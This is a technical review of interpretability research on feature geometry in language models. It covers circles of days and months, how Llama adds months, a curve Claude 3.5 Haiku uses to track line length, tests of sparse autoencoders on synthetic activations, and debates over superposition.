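In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues edited the activation vector at the token for the day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day or month and replaced the rest of the vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole vector from a question about that other day or month. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, the angle determined Mistral's answer.

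The models therefore read the day from its position on the circle. But they may not add by rotating around the circle, because the seven positions could also serve as seven separate labels. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) supports the label interpretation. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday, as if the circle represented time continuously. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, Gupta and colleagues found that stating a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

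They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for Wednesday halfway to that of a neighboring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle, from early to late, changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the activation steadily around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed in seven steps.

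The circle of days therefore seems to consist of seven separate items in calendar order, even though a linear probe can read a cosine and a sine from it. This result may not extend to continuous quantities such as color, because there are only seven days.

### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) traces how Llama 3.1 8B works out what month is six months after August. The model combines the month and the number at the last token, in the MLP of layer 18. If it did this by rotating a circle of months, a circle for the answer should appear there, but probes found none at that token until layers 22 to 25.

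At layer 18, the model instead represents the ordinary sum 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The main evidence comes from copying part of the activations from one prompt into another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February, and such transfers worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. Copying from the August question into an addition problem made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across such examples, the model gave the expected number, with or without the extra hundred, more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September.

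Layer 18 contains circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and other numbers suited to decimal arithmetic. On the circle of period 10, for example, 14 and 4 have the same position. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that compute sums on these circles. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

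This method loses the main advantage of a circle with twelve positions, which is that sums past twelve wrap around automatically. At least for offsets of up to a year, most of the model's errors were on questions where the answer falls in the next year. For some longer offsets, such as twenty months after October, the model computed the correct sum of 30 but named the wrong month.

This is compatible with the findings of Engels and colleagues, because they intervened earlier, at the token that names the month. The circle there can give the model its starting month, August, without being used in the addition. However, Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

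### A curve that measures a line of text

Some language models compute with a curved arrangement. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must work out how many characters the current line contains. In one example, the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and period, so the model should start a new line.

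The character count is a value-coding feature by definition, because a linear probe recovers it with an R² of 0.985. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. Ten sparse features also describe the curve, each responding to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters. The same arrangement can therefore be described as a set of detectors or as a continuous value.

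The curve lets the model compare the count with the line width. Attention compares two vectors through an inner product, which on matching curves can peak at a chosen difference between the two numbers. If both numbers lay along a single line, the inner product would grow with each of them and wouldn't indicate when they were close. Certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. This raises the cosine between matching vectors from about 0.25 to almost 1. Several heads use different offsets, and together they give a precise estimate of the characters remaining.

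The model's late layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions early in the model had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. They compared this with removing a random six-dimensional subspace. In the aluminum example, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model started a new line.

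Compression also helps shape this curve. In a simple calculation, Gurnee and colleagues started with many points on a circle, each similar only to its near neighbors, and kept the top five principal components. The result had the same kind of ripples. A shape can therefore result partly from a shortage of dimensions and still be essential to a computation.

### Separating causes from uses

Prieto and colleagues suggest finding the cause of a shape by checking whether it matches the pattern in which the features are active together. This works well in their testbeds, where the months are correlated and the numbers aren't. The check is less decisive for a language model, because its training text contains both circular correlations among months and questions about dates. A match shows only that co-occurrence could have produced the circle, so finding the actual cause would again require training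 models on edited text.

To find out whether a model uses a shape, researchers have to change the activations. The most informative tests set a feature to a new value at the layer and token where the computation takes place, then check for a specific new answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, show why looking at the shape is not enough. They gave language models a problem whose answer is the month as far after May as March is after January, which is July. They split the activation at the last token into parts that depend on one month, on two months jointly or on all three.

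In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the joint part for each pair of months was strongly organized by the difference between those two months. Removing the part for January and March around layer 15 sharply reduced accuracy, while removing the part for either of the other pairs barely changed it. Control prompts suggested that this organization can arise merely because the months appear in the same prompt. One can't infer which pair matters from the structure of the problem either, because adding the difference between January and May to March also gives July. Arora and colleagues had to intervene on the model to identify the pair it used.

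## Synthetic activations for testing sparse autoencoders

In the testbeds described so far, a network learns an arrangement of features and researchers measure it directly. In a language model, they first have to estimate the feature directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The clusters in the one-layer transformer and the groups of directions that led to the circles of weekdays both came from SAEs. To test how reliable these estimates are, researchers generate synthetic activations from directions they have chosen and check whether an SAE finds those directions.

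### How the test works

An SAE takes an activation vector h, computes a value z_j for each of its units, which researchers call latents, and reconstructs the vector from those values:

z = σ(Ah + a)

ĥ = Σ_j z_j v_j + c

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training sets A, a, c and the directions v_j. The function σ, such as ReLU, sets most of the values to zero. An SAE usually has many more latents than h has dimensions, but only a few are active on any one input. The original version minimizes

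‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

where λ sets the penalty for activity. The hope is that the true feature directions are the cheapest way to reconstruct the activations, so that each v_j ends up close to some w_i.

Later versions limit the activity in other ways:

- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each input.
- BatchTopK keeps k latents per input on average, so some inputs can use more than others.
- JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.
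- Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct the input from only the first few hundred latents, which pushes common, general features to the front.

To test an SAE, researchers train it on sums of known feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. The SAE receives only the sums.

### Two recovery scores

One kind of score measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones. Korznikov and colleagues take each true direction and find its cosine with the nearest learned one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead pair latents with features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total, and average the absolute cosines. They call this average the mean correlation coefficient. The one-to-one pairing prevents one latent from counting as a match for two features. Random directions score above zero, since with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a random latent has a cosine of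 about 0.15 with its nearest feature.

The other score measures whether a latent fires on the right inputs. Suppose a feature is active in 100 samples, and its latent fires in 120, including 90 of those 100. The precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and the recall is 90/100 = 0.9. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, about 0.82.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more, matched cosine similarity rose and F1 fell for every SAE. Strong activations make a direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference from other features.

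### Good reconstruction from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each feature active independently with probability 0.00625, so that 20 were active on average. To favor the SAEs, they matched them to the data, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in these activations but found almost none of the true directions. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction BatchTopK learned. TopK recovered 99.9% of the true directions from the same data.

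A sparse autoencoder could explain 67% of the variance here without learning any of the true directions. By a rough estimate, 3,200 unrelated random directions could explain about 90% of the variance in 100 dimensions if a greedy procedure picked 20 suitable ones for each input, because with so many to choose from, some will always point roughly the right way.

The true directions also overlap heavily. The inner product of an activation vector with a true direction is about 1 if the feature is active, and a random value with a standard deviation of about 0.5 if it is inactive. Since about 3,180 features are inactive, more than 50 of them will have values above 1 by chance. Even an SAE with perfect directions would therefore often activate the wrong latents. Korznikov and colleagues scored only the directions, so their 99.9% doesn't show that TopK identified which features were active.

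TopK's success shows that the data contain enough information to find the directions. The paper attributes TopK's advantage to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But BatchTopK differs only in averaging that limit over a batch, so the large gap between the two suggests that the other SAEs got stuck during training.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this can happen. It has two features with perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents. The first latent responds equally to either feature, outputting (1/2, 1/2), and the second never fires. The squared error is 1/2 whenever one feature is active alone. No small change to the encoder alone reduces this error, and neither does any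 change to the decoder alone. The second latent could reduce it, but receives no gradient because it never fires.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried a more realistic setting, in which each feature's probability of being active ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in 100. All four SAEs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. These percentages count rare and common features equally. Given the distribution of probabilities, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. So TopK may have missed little that affects a typical activation vector, but missing more than half of the features is a serious failure if the goal is to map all of them.

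### Random directions in language models

The true directions in a language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues asked a different question there, which was whether trained SAEs score better than SAEs with partly random weights. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared three baselines:

- a random decoder, with only the encoder trained
- a random encoder, with only the thresholds and the decoder trained
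- a restricted decoder, in which each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They measured explained variance and two kinds of usefulness. Probing tests whether a single latent can predict a property such as the language of a text. Editing tests whether replacing latents can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without affecting other facts about Paris. The results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma were:

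| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Restricted decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Another measure has a language model describe a latent from the texts that activate it, then tests whether the description predicts when the latent fires. The restricted decoder scored 0.88, close to the trained SAE's 0.90.

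Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported than the first. No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column of their results. Across both models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. In layer 19 of Gemma, all the editing scores were close to 0.5. The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5, and equal scores in that layer are weak evidence about how the SAEs compare.

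The restricted decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction can keep 0.8 of its random starting point and add 0.6 of any perpendicular direction, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with the direction it added. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a restricted direction has almost no chance of coming within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature, but their calculation doesn't rule out this partial alignment.

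The fully random decoder is a fairer test and the most relevant one for feature geometry. The SAE with this decoder scored only slightly lower on probing than the trained SAE, although the angles between its decoder directions contain no information about the features. Probing depends on when latents fire, which the trained encoder determines, so a good probing score doesn't show that the angles between an SAE's directions are right.

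TopK had no clear advantage over its random baselines in Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup. This doesn't follow from their results, because if the metrics can't show that an SAE has found the true features, they also can't show that TopK missed them.

### Correlated and hierarchical features

Real features are neither independent nor equally general. *SynthSAEBench* adds both kinds of structure to its 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate each sample in four steps:

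1. Draw a correlated random number for every feature, and mark the feature as active if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make a few features common and most of them rare.
2. Apply a hierarchy, which covers 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too. If several children of one parent are active, keep one at random.
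3. Draw a strength for each remaining feature, and scale a child's strength by its parent's.
4. Multiply the active directions by their strengths and add them up, together with a constant vector.

On average, 34 features are active. Interference is a much smaller problem than in the 100-dimensional data, because an active feature typically has a strength of 4 to 5, while the overlaps add noise of only about 1 to its readout. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reach an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

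The standard SAE for this benchmark has 4,096 latents, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types with different numbers of active latents and found several patterns that researchers had already reported for language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, despite reconstructing the activations poorly.
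- Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed best, but their latents were poor.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed almost equally well.
- Even the best SAE, with an F1 of about 0.88, detected features less accurately than linear probes.
- Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision.

The agreement is good evidence that the benchmark can rank types of SAE, but weak evidence that language models arrange their features as the generator does, since quite different arrangements could produce the same rankings. The comparison also leaves out plain TopK, the only type that recovered the directions in the simpler data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran TopK on *SynthSAEBench*, it again scored higher than the three other types they tried.

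A matching-pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder, instead of computing all latents at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the same features, which makes the features overlap more. With fewer dimensions, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance even though both its recovery scores fell, while the other SAEs explained less.

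Geometry accounts for much of this. The best of 4,096 random directions explains about 5% of an arbitrary vector in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. In a crowded space, each step can remove a good part of what remains, whether or not the chosen direction belongs to an active feature. A more flexible encoder exploits these accidental matches better, so its reconstruction can improve while its features get worse.

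### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Because researchers can't compute recovery scores for a language model, they rely on indirect benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses *SynthSAEBench* to check whether three of these benchmarks favor SAEs that recover more of the true features. The paper rebuilds each benchmark with generated features and applies it to 35 trained SAEs and a perfect SAE, in which each latent has the direction of a true feature and fires exactly when that feature does.

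Besides probing, the study covers two benchmarks that remove latents. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for recognizing one class, such as one profession, and checks that the classifiers for other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which all doctors are male. It then removes the latents associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. The rank correlations with matched cosine similarity were:

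| Benchmark | Latents used or removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for combinations of features | 16 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Spurious correlation removal also gave the perfect SAE a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of 10 latents. This is a serious problem for the benchmark, regardless of how realistic the generator is. The correlations are less reliable, since the one for this benchmark ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 depending on the details of the synthetic data. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the scores on both benchmarks fell during training when 500 latents were removed, which also suggests that the benchmarks don't measure quality.

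Probing performed best, but it stops distinguishing between SAEs too early. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with accuracy above 0.99, although their matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This helps reconcile the study with Korznikov and colleagues' results, since a benchmark can rank trained SAEs in roughly the right order and still give a high score to one with random directions. The study couldn't check the editing test or the test based on written descriptions, because the generated features have no associated text.

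### Circles, spheres and tori

The synthetic features described so far are all single directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested SAEs on data made of shapes, like the circles and curves that researchers find in language models. They used eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, tori, helices and line segments, with six versions of each. They placed each of the 48 shapes in its own random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. To make a sample, they picked four shapes, chose a random point on each, summed the four points and added a little noise.

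Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a TopK SAE with 512 latents could represent a shape:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the shape. For a circle, the group should have two latents, because a circle lies in a plane.
- Shattering: different latents represent different parts of the shape, as if each month had its own latent.
- Dilution: many overlapping latents share the shape, and no small group accounts for it.

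They trained SAEs with 3 to 25 active latents and measured how well a few latents could reconstruct each shape. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. They shattered the shapes with fewer and diluted them with many more.

The standard for capture is too strict for closed shapes. Latents can't be negative, so two of them can reproduce only the points between their directions, which is less than half of a circle centered at zero. Covering the whole circle requires at least three latents, for example 120 degrees apart, with no more than two active at a time. Some spreading of a shape over several latents is therefore unavoidable and doesn't mean the SAE has failed.

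The score also peaks at a surprisingly low number of active latents. Four allows only one latent per shape in each sample, but reproducing the exact position on four shapes should take about ten, since each shape occupies between one and four dimensions. The score may be high at four partly because the SAE uses fewer latents for each shape, so a small group covers more of the reconstruction. In a separate analysis of which latents fire together, the groups for each shape were clearest at 8 to 16 active latents.

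The 48 shapes in this test also need only 126 dimensions in total, counting one for each line segment, and 128 are available. The test therefore doesn't meet Bhalla and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires the total to exceed the number of available dimensions. The random subspaces still overlap, but the experiment doesn't show what an SAE would do if shapes had to share dimensions.

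In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers examined representations of days, years, temperatures, colors and other ordered properties. None of the SAEs captured these shapes with a compact group of latents. For years, most SAEs had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues compared several similarity measures for grouping related latents, using three latents each for days, colors and temperatures. Two measures of which latents fire together separated the three groups, but the cosines between the latents' directions didn't. Although nine latents are a small sample, the result is a reason to be cautious about methods that group SAE directions by cosine, including the one that first found the circles of weekdays. Different SAEs also learned quite different directions from the same model, while their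 activity along a given shape was much more consistent. The shape may therefore be a more reliable finding than the angles between the latents that describe it.

### The missing link between overlap and co-occurrence

All these generators choose directions at random. Bhalla and colleagues give each shape an internal geometry but place the shapes at random relative to one another. In *SynthSAEBench*, "golden retriever" always occurs with "dog", but its direction is no closer to that of "dog" than to any other. The additional correlations are weak. At the standard setting, the random numbers for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 or -0.05, compared with about 0.55 between neighboring months in the circular data.

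In BOWS, by contrast, the network learns the directions and often gives similar ones to words that occur together. Suppose two features of strength 1 often occur together, and the cosine between their directions is ρ. An SAE could merge them into one latent that points halfway between them. When both features are active, the merged latent reconstructs them perfectly and uses one latent instead of two. When only one is active, the squared error is (1 − ρ)/2, which is 0.5 for perpendicular directions and 0.2 for ρ = 0.6. Merging therefore causes less error when the network has given the features similar directions, so a benchmark with random directions will underestimate how often merging happens.

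Merging would also be harder to detect. The merged direction has a cosine of √((1 + ρ)/2) with each of the two true directions, which is 0.71 if they are perpendicular and 0.89 if ρ = 0.6. In the second case, a nearest-direction score with a cut-off of 0.8 would count both features as recovered, although the SAE can't tell them apart. One-to-one matching and F1 would detect the error better.

Methods designed for random directions may also rely on properties that other directions lack. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) introduce BeFOND, which finds the active features through repeated adjustment instead of a single encoder step. Once one feature accounts for part of the activation vector, BeFOND reduces the evidence for other features with overlapping directions. The researchers compare this to working out whether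 rain or a sprinkler wet the grass. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely.

On *SynthSAEBench*, with one latent per feature, BeFOND recovered directions and detected rare features better than the methods Vafaii and colleagues compared it with. It also did better on probing with a single latent and on editing in Gemma 2 2B. However, it assumes that features occur independently. If a network gives "Christmas" and "December" similar directions because they occur together, evidence for one should also make the other more likely. BeFOND would model only the competition between them, so it might miss one when both are present. Vafaii and colleagues suggest modeling such dependencies in future work.

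Building a benchmark with learned geometry would mean training a network on known features, passing its activations to an SAE, and comparing the SAE's directions with the network's own feature directions. BOWS could supply the data, although its samples have far more active features than *SynthSAEBench*'s. Besides scoring individual directions, the benchmark could compare all the angles between SAE directions with the angles between the network's feature directions. This would show whether a cluster of SAE directions reflects a cluster of real features or several near-copies of one feature, the open question about the base64 features in the one-layer transformer.

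Such a benchmark would also allow a control that randomly reassigns the same directions to the features and generates the activations again. The directions, their overlaps and the pattern of active features would stay the same, but similar directions would no longer belong to features that occur together. Any difference in the SAE's scores would come from removing this link between similarity and co-occurrence.

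*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* mentions two kinds of evaluation with partial ground truth. One uses Othello and chess, where the state of the board is known, and the other compares SAEs with directions estimated from labeled examples. In both, researchers know which properties to look for, but they have to estimate the true directions because the network learned its own geometry.

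## Which findings carry over to language models

A finding carries over fully if a trained language model shows the same pattern for the same reason. The table pairs each main finding from the testbeds with the closest test researchers have run in a language model. Most of these tests check whether the pattern appears but not why.

| Finding | Testbed | Test in a language model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
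| Sparse features form opposite pairs, triangles and other regular shapes | ReLU autoencoder with independent features | no direct search | untested |
| Features that occur together have similar directions | BOWS | comparison of SAE directions with co-occurrence in Gemma 2 2B | confirmed for broad topics, cause untested |
| Weight decay preserves clusters in wide networks | BOWS | pretraining with different amounts of weight decay, but no measurement of clusters | untested |
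| Months form a circle in calendar order | generated months, BOWS, word vectors | PCA on activations in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B | confirmed, cause untested |
| The circle survives when researchers delete the links between months | word vectors from edited counts | no training on edited text | untested |
| Networks add on circles that match the modulus | addition modulo 113 | activation edits during month arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B | contradicted in this model |
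| Networks represent beliefs about hidden states | transformers trained on Mess3 and similar data | none on ordinary text | untested |
| SAEs can reconstruct well from mostly wrong directions | synthetic activations | comparison with partly random SAEs in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B | untested, because the true directions are unknown |
| Loss falls in inverse proportion to width | ReLU autoencoder with features of unequal frequency | loss of four families of models | roughly confirmed, cause untested |

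### Regular shapes

Nobody appears to have searched a language model directly for the triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes found in the ReLU autoencoder. The closest result is in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which examines SAE latents that are active on a large share of inputs. Many of these latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and the more often a latent is active, the more clearly it belongs to such a pair.

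In the ReLU autoencoder, an opposite pair stores two separate features that are rarely active together. The dense latents are active often, and the paper suggests that each opposite pair of them represents a single line. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them for a quantity that can be positive or negative. These pairs are therefore evidence about the SAE's constraints, but only weak evidence about how the model shares dimensions among features.

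Other researchers have reported that categories form polytopes in language models, but Prieto and colleagues note that these polytopes differ from the regular ones in the ReLU autoencoder. Irregular polytopes are nearly unavoidable in a space with thousands of dimensions. Any four points that don't lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, so the directions for four kinds of animal would almost certainly form one. For that tetrahedron to be regular, its six edges would also have to be equal.

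Theory gives little reason to expect regular shapes in models as large as language models. Guo and colleagues associate these shapes with networks that have few dimensions and few active features, whereas language models have many of both. A search for them would also depend on the quality of the SAE. If the SAE splits one feature into near-copies or misses a neighboring feature, the dimensionality scores change even though the model is the same.

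### Clusters

The evidence for clusters is much better. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAE latents that fire on the same stretches of text also have similar directions. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and ran it on 50,000 documents. They counted two latents as occurring together if both were active within the same block of 256 tokens, so the blocks correspond to the samples in BOWS.

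They first grouped the latents by co-occurrence alone, ignoring their directions. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. They then checked in two ways whether the directions reflected these groups:

- They grouped the latents again, this time by the cosines between their directions, and measured how well the two groupings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above that for shuffled labels.
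- They trained a classifier to predict a latent's group from its direction. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

These figures rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. With 16,000 latents, even a weak relationship would be many standard deviations from chance. The directions and the activity also come from the same SAE. Two latents with similar encoder directions respond to similar activations, so they tend to fire on the same text, which may account for some of the agreement. Repeating the analysis on *SynthSAEBench* could test this, because features that occur together there have unrelated directions, so any agreement would come from the SAE.

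Li and colleagues also looked for parallelograms, such as man, woman, king and queen, in which the step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen. Their first search among SAE directions found mostly noise. They then examined the model's activations for known word pairs, such as countries and their capitals. Directions unrelated to meaning distorted the parallelograms. The largest of these directions mainly reflected word length, which put "Switzerland" out of place.

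Removing these directions made the parallelograms much clearer. However, the method used, linear discriminant analysis, starts from labels that assign each word pair to a relation and picks the dimensions that best separate the relations. It would probably produce some improvement even for arbitrary groups of pairs, and repeating the analysis with shuffled labels would show how much.

At the largest scale, the SAE directions are spread unevenly through the space. The variances along their principal components decline as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 in layer 12, compared with −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. If the power law held exactly, the 100th component would have about 11% of the variance of the first in layer 12 and about a third in the other two layers.

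An account based on correlations predicts an uneven spread, because a network that uses shared structure puts many directions into few dimensions. Without further assumptions, it doesn't predict the difference between layers, since all layers process the same text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why any of these structures form.

### Weight decay

In BOWS, clusters faded in wide networks trained without weight decay but remained visible with strong weight decay. No published experiment appears to have tested this in a language model, although at least two have varied weight decay in pretraining.

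*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) studied the unembedding vectors. With stronger weight decay, these vectors spread out more evenly and their average cosine similarity fell, but the average cosine similarity of the final-layer activations barely changed. The paper concludes that strong weight decay keeps representations from clustering along any particular direction.

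This doesn't necessarily contradict the BOWS result, because average cosine similarity is a poor measure of semantic clusters. Suppose all the vectors share a common component, so that two words from the same topic have a cosine of 0.6 and two words from different topics have a cosine of 0.4. Removing the common component lowers these to 0.33 and 0. The average falls, but the topics become easier to tell apart.

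Such common components can have causes unrelated to topics. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work that links the uneven spread of representations to token frequency and to using the same vectors for input and output.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a result closer to BOWS. Linear probes that classified texts by type were generally more accurate, at every layer, for models pretrained with more weight decay. Clusters would help such a probe, but the result doesn't show that related features lie close together, because the probe needs only a flat boundary between the types. A direct test would be to compare models that differ only in weight decay and count how many of each word's nearest neighbors share its category.

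### Circles, belief states and SAE failures

The circle of months has the most support of any shape in the table. Karkada and colleagues derived its order and ripples from word counts, and both appear in Gemma. Such clear shapes may be uncommon, though. Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 groups of SAE directions from Mistral 7B, and only the days and months stood out. They looked at plots of a few principal components, so they could have missed more complicated shapes. A model that represents months in a circle also doesn't necessarily use the circle to calculate, since Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers.

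Belief states are difficult to test on ordinary text because researchers don't know the process that generates it, and without it they can't calculate the correct beliefs. Karkada and colleagues cite a related experiment in which the prompt was a random walk on a lattice and the language model's representations took on a corresponding shape. A model can therefore build a geometry from the sequence it is reading, but in this experiment the geometry corresponded to positions on a lattice, not to probabilities. Prompting a language model with long Mess3 sequences would be a closer test, because researchers could calculate the correct beliefs exactly.

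Several SAE rankings from *SynthSAEBench* match those from language models. It is unknown whether SAEs for language models also reconstruct well from wrong directions, because nobody can compare their directions with the true ones.

### Does superposition explain where features lie?

Jake Mendel, in the forum post *sae feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), argues that the clusters and circles reveal a gap in the theory of superposition. Mendel's test of an explanation is whether someone could use it to rebuild a working copy of a model's activation space. An explanation based on superposition would have three parts:

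1. a list of the model's features, described in words
2. the rule that each activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions
3. a statement that the exact directions don't matter as long as they are nearly perpendicular.

A copy built from this description would have the right features active on the right inputs, but the days of the week would no longer form a circle, and related features would no longer be neighbors. Mendel argues that such a copy contains less information and is less usable by a model. Supplying the SAE's full table of directions would fix the copy but wouldn't explain anything, because nobody understands the table.

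Mendel also suspects that circles are only the most visible case. They are easy to plot because they lie in a plane, and researchers already knew about circular addition, which primed them to notice circles.

The mathematics supports the claim that a list of readable features doesn't determine their geometry. Suppose two features have the nearly identical directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.995. Linear readouts along (1, −10) and (0, 10) still recover both values exactly. These readout vectors are long and would amplify any noise, but readability alone doesn't rule out the arrangement. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* derives how many dimensions linear readability requires, and likewise finds that its results only partly constrain the geometry.

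Mendel concedes in the post that a more sophisticated third part could specify the correlations between features. Adam Scherlis, the first author of the earlier work on capacity, raised the main objection in a review of the post. He wrote that this concession is "giving the entire game away", because the correlations contain all the interesting structure. Another commenter pointed out that the correlations between all pairs of features determine everything except an overall rotation of the space.

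Whether this reply explains anything depends on what "correlation" means. If it means the overlap between two feature directions, the reply is true but explains nothing, because the table of overlaps (the Gram matrix) is the geometry itself. If it means how often two features are active together, the testbeds show that the reply explains only part of the geometry. The same twelve generated months formed a circle, opposite pairs or nearly perpendicular directions depending on the width of the ReLU autoencoder. Predicting the geometry from co-occurrence also requires knowing the width, the loss and the training settings.

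With these additions, accounts based on co-occurrence are a good answer to Mendel for the months. A function of the distance between two months, with one adjustable number, predicts the circle and its ripples. The terms of this description are easy to understand, and someone could rebuild the arrangement from it.

They do less well for clusters. The 10,000 words of BOWS have about 50 million pairs, and the 100 million features in Mendel's example would have about 5 quadrillion. Mendel is unsure whether a person can be said to understand a large correlation matrix. Symmetries and category trees can compress parts of such a matrix, as they did for months, chords and animals, but nobody has compressed the matrix for a whole language model.

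Co-occurrence also doesn't explain shapes that arise from a task, such as the circles in networks that add uncorrelated numbers. Mendel considers the possibility of a new theory replacing superposition altogether. The example is an imaginary space in which the distance between two sentences always matches their difference in meaning. Sentences about similar things would cluster there, and an SAE might work well, even though the clusters would only be a consequence of the layout. Evidence from co-occurrence doesn't rule this out, because texts with similar meanings also share words, so both theories predict that related features will be close together.

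### A numerical prediction about loss

The comparisons so far are mostly about whether a shape appears. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, instead used a testbed to predict the rate at which a language model's loss falls as the model gets wider.

The ReLU autoencoder's training data consisted of independent features of unequal frequency. In many runs, the frequency of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α. Weight decay controlled how many features the network stored. With ordinary weight decay, the network stored only about as many features as it had dimensions. Negative weight decay, which pulls the length of each feature's direction toward 1, made it store all the features.

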